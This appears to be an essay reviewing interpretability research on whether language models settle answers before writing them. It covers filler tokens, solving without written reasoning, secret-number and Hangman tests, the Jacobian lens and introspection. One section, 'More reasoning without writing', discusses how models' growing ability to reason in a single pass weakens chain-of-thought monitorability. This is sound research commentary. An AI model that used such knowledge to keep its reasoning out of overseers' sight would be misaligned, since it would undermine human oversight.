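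*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined the internals of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The researchers took the keys and values cached at the filler positions for one problem and inserted them into a run on another, and the answers switched accordingly. Because the filler text carries no information about the problem, the switch must come from what the network had computed at those positions. The evidence is stronger because both sets of keys and values came from normal runs.

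With the logit lens, the researchers saw retrieved facts appear in earlier layers and the combined result in late ones. They also recovered intermediate values from the hidden states with 82% to 94% accuracy, using a language model to pick them out from the decoded tokens. Without the language model, the right value was among the top two tokens 35% to 85% of the time. Filler helped whether the researchers supplied it or the model wrote it.

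The table also includes DeepSeek V3, which showed no clear benefit from filler. The results probably differ because the tasks do. *Reading Between the Dots* used tasks that divide easily into parts, such as looking up several facts and combining them, while many of the arithmetic problems contain nested brackets that a model has to work out in order.

### More reasoning without writing

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability improves with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model produced by pretraining). Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a lower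 value means better predictions of real text.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and how well the finished model does without written reasoning. A plausible reason is that people often write down a result and leave out the work behind it. To predict "408" after "17 × 24 =", a network has to do the multiplication in a single pass, and training rewards it for doing so.

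If a newer model can solve a problem in one forward pass and older models couldn't, the written steps constrain its answer less than they did theirs, because it can also reach the answer without them. Newer models may still use the reasoning they write, and showing that they ignore it would require truncation and corruption tests on those models. The steps should still matter for problems too long to solve in one pass.

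The architecture can change how long a problem has to be before the model needs written steps. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that runs some of its layers several times at each position. Looping lets lower layers use results from higher ones without the model first writing a token. A model with 40 layers that runs 20 of them four times has an effective depth of 100. If the number of loops is fixed, the depth is still limited, so a long enough list of swaps will again require the model to write down the order as it goes.

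## Is anything settled before it is written?

Sceptics about planning sometimes say that a language model is only a probability distribution over the next token. This can mean that the network outputs a probability for every token and a decoding method picks one, which is true of any autoregressive model, including one that plans. It can also mean that no structured computation produces the probabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments. For example, editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves to match, and swapping binding vectors makes a model say Alice is in Bangkok. Or it can mean that nothing about the coming text is fixed until the model samples it. This is harder to assess because some texts leave much more open than others.

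### Twenty questions without an object

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the claim with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chat model to think of an object, tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions, then gives up. The model names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time.

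In a guessing game, a player can give consistent answers without having chosen an object. Suppose the only possible objects are an elephant, a mouse, a ship and a coin, all equally likely. One player secretly picks one and answers truthfully. A second player picks nothing, answers "Is it alive?" and "Is it bigger than a person?" by tossing a coin each time, and then names the only object that fits. The first player produces "yes, yes, elephant" with probability ¼, the chance of picking the elephant. The second player produces it with probability ½ × ½ × 1 = ¼. The probabilities also match for the other three possible transcripts, so a reader can't tell from transcripts alone which player produced them.

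Replaying a guessing game from the middle can show whether the player had already chosen an object. In replays that start after a "yes" to the first question, a player who had chosen one names the same animal every time, while a player who hadn't names an elephant in half the replays and a mouse in the other half.

Shanahan and colleagues extend the point to the characters a model plays. They draw on Janus's 2022 "Simulators" view, in which a language model is a simulator that can produce any number of characters. The start of a conversation may fit a patient assistant, a sarcastic one and a dishonest one, and each new sentence makes some of these less likely. Shanahan and colleagues call the remaining set a superposition, a term from quantum physics, and say that sampling collapses it. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns twenty questions into a web application for students, compares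 the game to a "surprise version" that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described, in which the answer emerges from the questions.

The simulator view describes what a model might write and leaves open how the network computes it. Shanahan and colleagues say they don't mean to imply that a model represents the characters internally. A network could give "elephant" and "mouse" equal probability because its hidden state represents both animals, or because that state represents only "alive" and the network works out the candidates when it has to name one. Small transformers learn belief states, which shows that a network can represent several possibilities with their probabilities.

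### Asking about a hidden number

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then asked a single question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?", and ran each of the ten questions 200 times in separate conversations. If a model has a number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1, whichever numbers it tends to choose:

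Σᵢ P(yes | "Is it i?") = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, meaning they denied almost every number. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o came to 1.09, mostly because it said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials. People asked to name a number also favour 7. The same model's total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

A total far from 1 rules out a fixed number that the model reports accurately. But a model with no fixed number would also get a total of 1 if it answered "yes" to each question one time in ten, so that result doesn't show that a number was fixed.

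No ordinary chat model could secretly choose a fresh number in each of these conversations. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why with a similar test. The model sees ten numbered options, has to choose one secretly, and replies only "DONE". At that point, every run contains the same text. The hidden states are computed from that text, so they are the same too. If two runs later name different options, the difference must have arisen after that reply. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the two models tested, spread their later answers over all ten options.

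The same models reliably kept to a secret choice when it was in the text. When the prompt contained "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov had a model sample a choice and then added it to the text, the model's later preference matched that choice in about 99% of branches. The models had failed in the first version because no choice existed for them to remember.

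Huang and colleagues also blame the lack of a hidden state for contradictions in longer games. GPT-4o had to answer up to 250 comparison questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It completed 13.5% of 200 games without contradicting itself. When the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, that figure rose only to 27.5%. Many of the contradictions must therefore come from mistakes in the comparisons.

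Their last test is a mind-reading trick. The model has to think of four numbers, then rearrange and discard them following instructions that guarantee the last number left equals one set aside earlier. Models that answered directly named two matching numbers in at most 26% of trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in all 150. This doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 had chosen numbers at the start, because the trick works with any four numbers and a reasoning model can make some up at the end and work through the steps in writing.

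### Secrets that follow from the text

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument about hidden choices as a theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the player sees "_ a _ e", which fits both "game" and "lake", and guesses "m". The host must say yes if the word is "game" and no if it is "lake". A model that sees only the public conversation has the same probability of saying yes in either case, so it can't reliably be right in both.

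To test this, the group copied each conversation into several branches after four turns. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other candidates. Four open models passed in 2% to 12% of Hangman games. Chat software usually deletes a model's private reasoning after each turn, but when the researchers kept it, the same models passed in 82% to 98% of games. A short private note, updated every turn, worked about as well for three of the four models. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for assistants that host Bulls and Cows, a number-guessing game. The system would commit to a number before scoring any guesses.

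Keeping the reasoning wasn't always enough. In a second task, where the model played a patient with a secret illness, the pass rate with private reasoning ranged from 16% to 82%.

The theorem rules out a host that could have either word after the same conversation, but it allows a host that always has the same word. If a network computed "game" from "Let's play Hangman!" every time, it could recompute the word at each turn and answer consistently while storing only the text. The secret word would be settled before the model wrote it, but it would be the same in every game that began the same way.

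The low pass rates suggest that the tested models seldom do this. GPT-4o came closer with its hidden number. At a temperature of 0.1, its total was 0.985, and it said "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials, almost as if its secret number were always 7.

### The Jacobian lens

A hidden state that follows from the text can still contain a definite word that the text doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such words in Anthropic's Claude models. They introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. For each layer k, they compute

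Jₖ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(k, t), over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 texts

lens(hₖ) = softmax(U norm(Jₖhₖ))

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry measures how much one number in the final hidden state at position t′ changes per small change in one number in the layer-k state at position t. Averaging over many texts removes effects that depend on a particular context. After the usual normalising step, the unembedding U converts the result into scores for words. Replacing Jₖ with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens.

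Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "soccer" and the second as the score for "rugby". If the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers, a state of (3, 1) favours "rugby". The logit lens would score "soccer" 3 and "rugby" 1. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the state by J, which gives (1, 3), so it correctly ranks "rugby" first.

Every vocabulary token has its own direction in the hidden state, called its lens vector. In the middle layers, about 25 of these vectors are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the state the J-space.

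Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model wrote "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the state's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors and left everything else unchanged, the model wrote "Rugby". Because the swap changed the answer, the paper uses this result to answer the objection that the J-space might track the model's computation without affecting it, as a scoreboard tracks a game.

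They repeated the test across 14 categories, with target words that had started outside the model's ten most likely answers. They also built a separate vector for each concept, from the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder:

| What the researchers swapped | Target reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors | 88% |
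| The part of the concept vectors inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder, scaled to the same size | 5% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance, yet it had most of the effect on the answer. When the group held the relevant lens components at their original values, the remainder's 5% fell to zero. (Reaching the top five is a weaker result than the model actually writing the word.)

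Some of this effect is unsurprising, because the lens picks out directions by their influence on output. Swapping a word that is not itself the answer gives better evidence. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps like this produced the matching new answer in 70% of 50 such prompts. They took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the "spider" vector wasn't just another representation of "8". Swapping a planned rhyme word also changed both the rhyme and an earlier word in the line.

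### When did the model choose soccer?

The sport test doesn't show that the model selected soccer when it processed the instruction to think of a sport. The researchers read the lens at the last position before the answer, where any model about to write "Soccer" will rank it highly, and they made the swap at all positions at once. "Soccer" might therefore have become the top candidate only at the colon.

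Another test gives better evidence about timing. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and began its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. The most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown in the user's message, at the comma after "If so". When the researchers added the vector for "lightning" to the hidden states over the user's message, the model named lightning, but only when it reported the thought. The same method worked for most of the concepts they tried. A word represented in the prompt's hidden states can therefore determine a report several tokens later, at least when a researcher puts it there.

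A specific word can also be present inside the model while it writes about something else. The group told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through copying "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange", although the instruction named no particular fruit. When the group told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In the last few layers, the lens showed the next piece of the copied word instead.

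A researcher could test whether a model playing twenty questions chooses its object before naming it. They could read the lens as soon as the model agrees to play, swap the highest-ranked object for another at that position only, and check whether the model later names the new one.

The network can also settle on one of two possibilities within a single pass, before any sampling. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …". In the early layers, the hidden state shifted gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way up the network, it stayed close to one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. The model never receives such mixtures in normal use, and the experiment tested how it interprets a word rather than how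 it chooses one.

The J-space doesn't control everything the model writes. The group gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when told to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Something else in the network must determine the language of the text, much as the recurrent state did in the hybrid models.

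Removing the most active lens vectors across many layers was similarly selective in its effects. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions and classify sentiment, but its accuracy on multi-step questions dropped to near zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps contained results it would otherwise have had to keep in its hidden states.

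### How far the workspace comparison goes

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed brain system that holds a small amount of information and makes it available to many other processes. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop that theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the discovery a landmark but also list differences from the brain.

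In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, which the theory calls ignition. After Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that the Anthropic team had not shown ignition, the team added the experiment with mixed countries. Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition not fully demonstrated. They also note that 25 active words is far more than the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. But many of these words describe the same thing, and a later analysis found only about six coherent ideas across all layers.

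A more important difference for whether a model can keep a secret object in mind is that the brain has loops of activity that can sustain a thought without new input. A transformer has no such loops and computes only when it processes tokens. Dehaene and Naccache point out that successive layers can partly make up for this, as can the model's own output, which becomes new input. But nothing in the network is active between two turns of a game.

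They suggested testing whether the J-space helps to connect words across a gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of other words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" would always end with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word after longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

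Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with the Anthropic team while it was in progress, so their assessment isn't fully independent. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects the invited responses, including theirs and one by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the J-space involves subjective experience, and the evidence about what a model settles in advance doesn't depend on the answer.

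### Disowning a word

If a model leans towards a word before writing it, the model might be able to detect that leaning at later positions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested this with a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn. The researchers prefilled an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and in the next turn the model described it as an accident. When they also added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states before the prefilled word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Lindsey found the strongest signs of this in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

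The cache doesn't record who wrote "bread", but the model can compare the word with the states before it, which still contain some information about what was likely to come next. The prefill experiment suggests that some models can use this information, at least when someone asks about it.

If this kind of check detects whether a word fits what the model was already likely to write, rather than who wrote it, the model should sometimes report that it didn't write an improbable word it sampled. It should also sometimes report that it wrote a prefilled word, if it would probably have produced that word anyway.

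### A leaning and a draw

A model can lean clearly towards an answer well before it writes it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even, with the verdict on the last of five lines. At each earlier token, they compared the probabilities of the two verdicts as continuations:

δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

The answer counted as stable once |δ| was at least 2 and the favoured verdict didn't change again before the model wrote its verdict. At |δ| = 2, the favoured verdict has about 88% of the probability the two verdicts share. In the main versions of the task, the answer became stable an average of 17 to 31 tokens before it could be read from the text. In one version, the model got 16% of the problems wrong, but the verdict it favoured just before answering always matched the one it wrote.

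The numbers in the prompt determine the right answer, so the model wasn't making a free choice as it does in twenty questions. It also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token at each step. With sampling at a temperature of 1, a model leaning 88% toward one answer would write something else about one time in eight. When Zhang and colleagues steered the hidden states, they could shift δ but not reliably change the written answer, so a leaning measured partway through the text doesn't fully control what the model writes later.

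Shkolnikov measured how sampling affects whether a model gives the answer it ranks as most likely. The study gave models a log with, for instance, seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. In most cases, the models assigned the higher probability to the true answer. The sampling settings often removed the less likely answer, but where the false answer remained possible, about one sampled reply in five was false. Some of these false replies contradicted the answer the model had ranked first.

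The claim that nothing is fixed until the model samples it is therefore right about choices between continuations that all have a substantial probability, because the random draw decides between them. But often one token is nearly certain before the draw. The carrot couplet falls in between, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had narrowed the ending to a few candidates without necessarily having picked one.

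A state rebuilt from the text can be as structured as one kept in memory. A chess player with no memory who is given the list of moves before each turn can work out the position again, reason about the board and plan several moves ahead. If the player always reasons in the same way, the same list of moves will lead to the same plan. But if the player chooses a plan by tossing a coin, they can carry it into the next turn only by writing it down.
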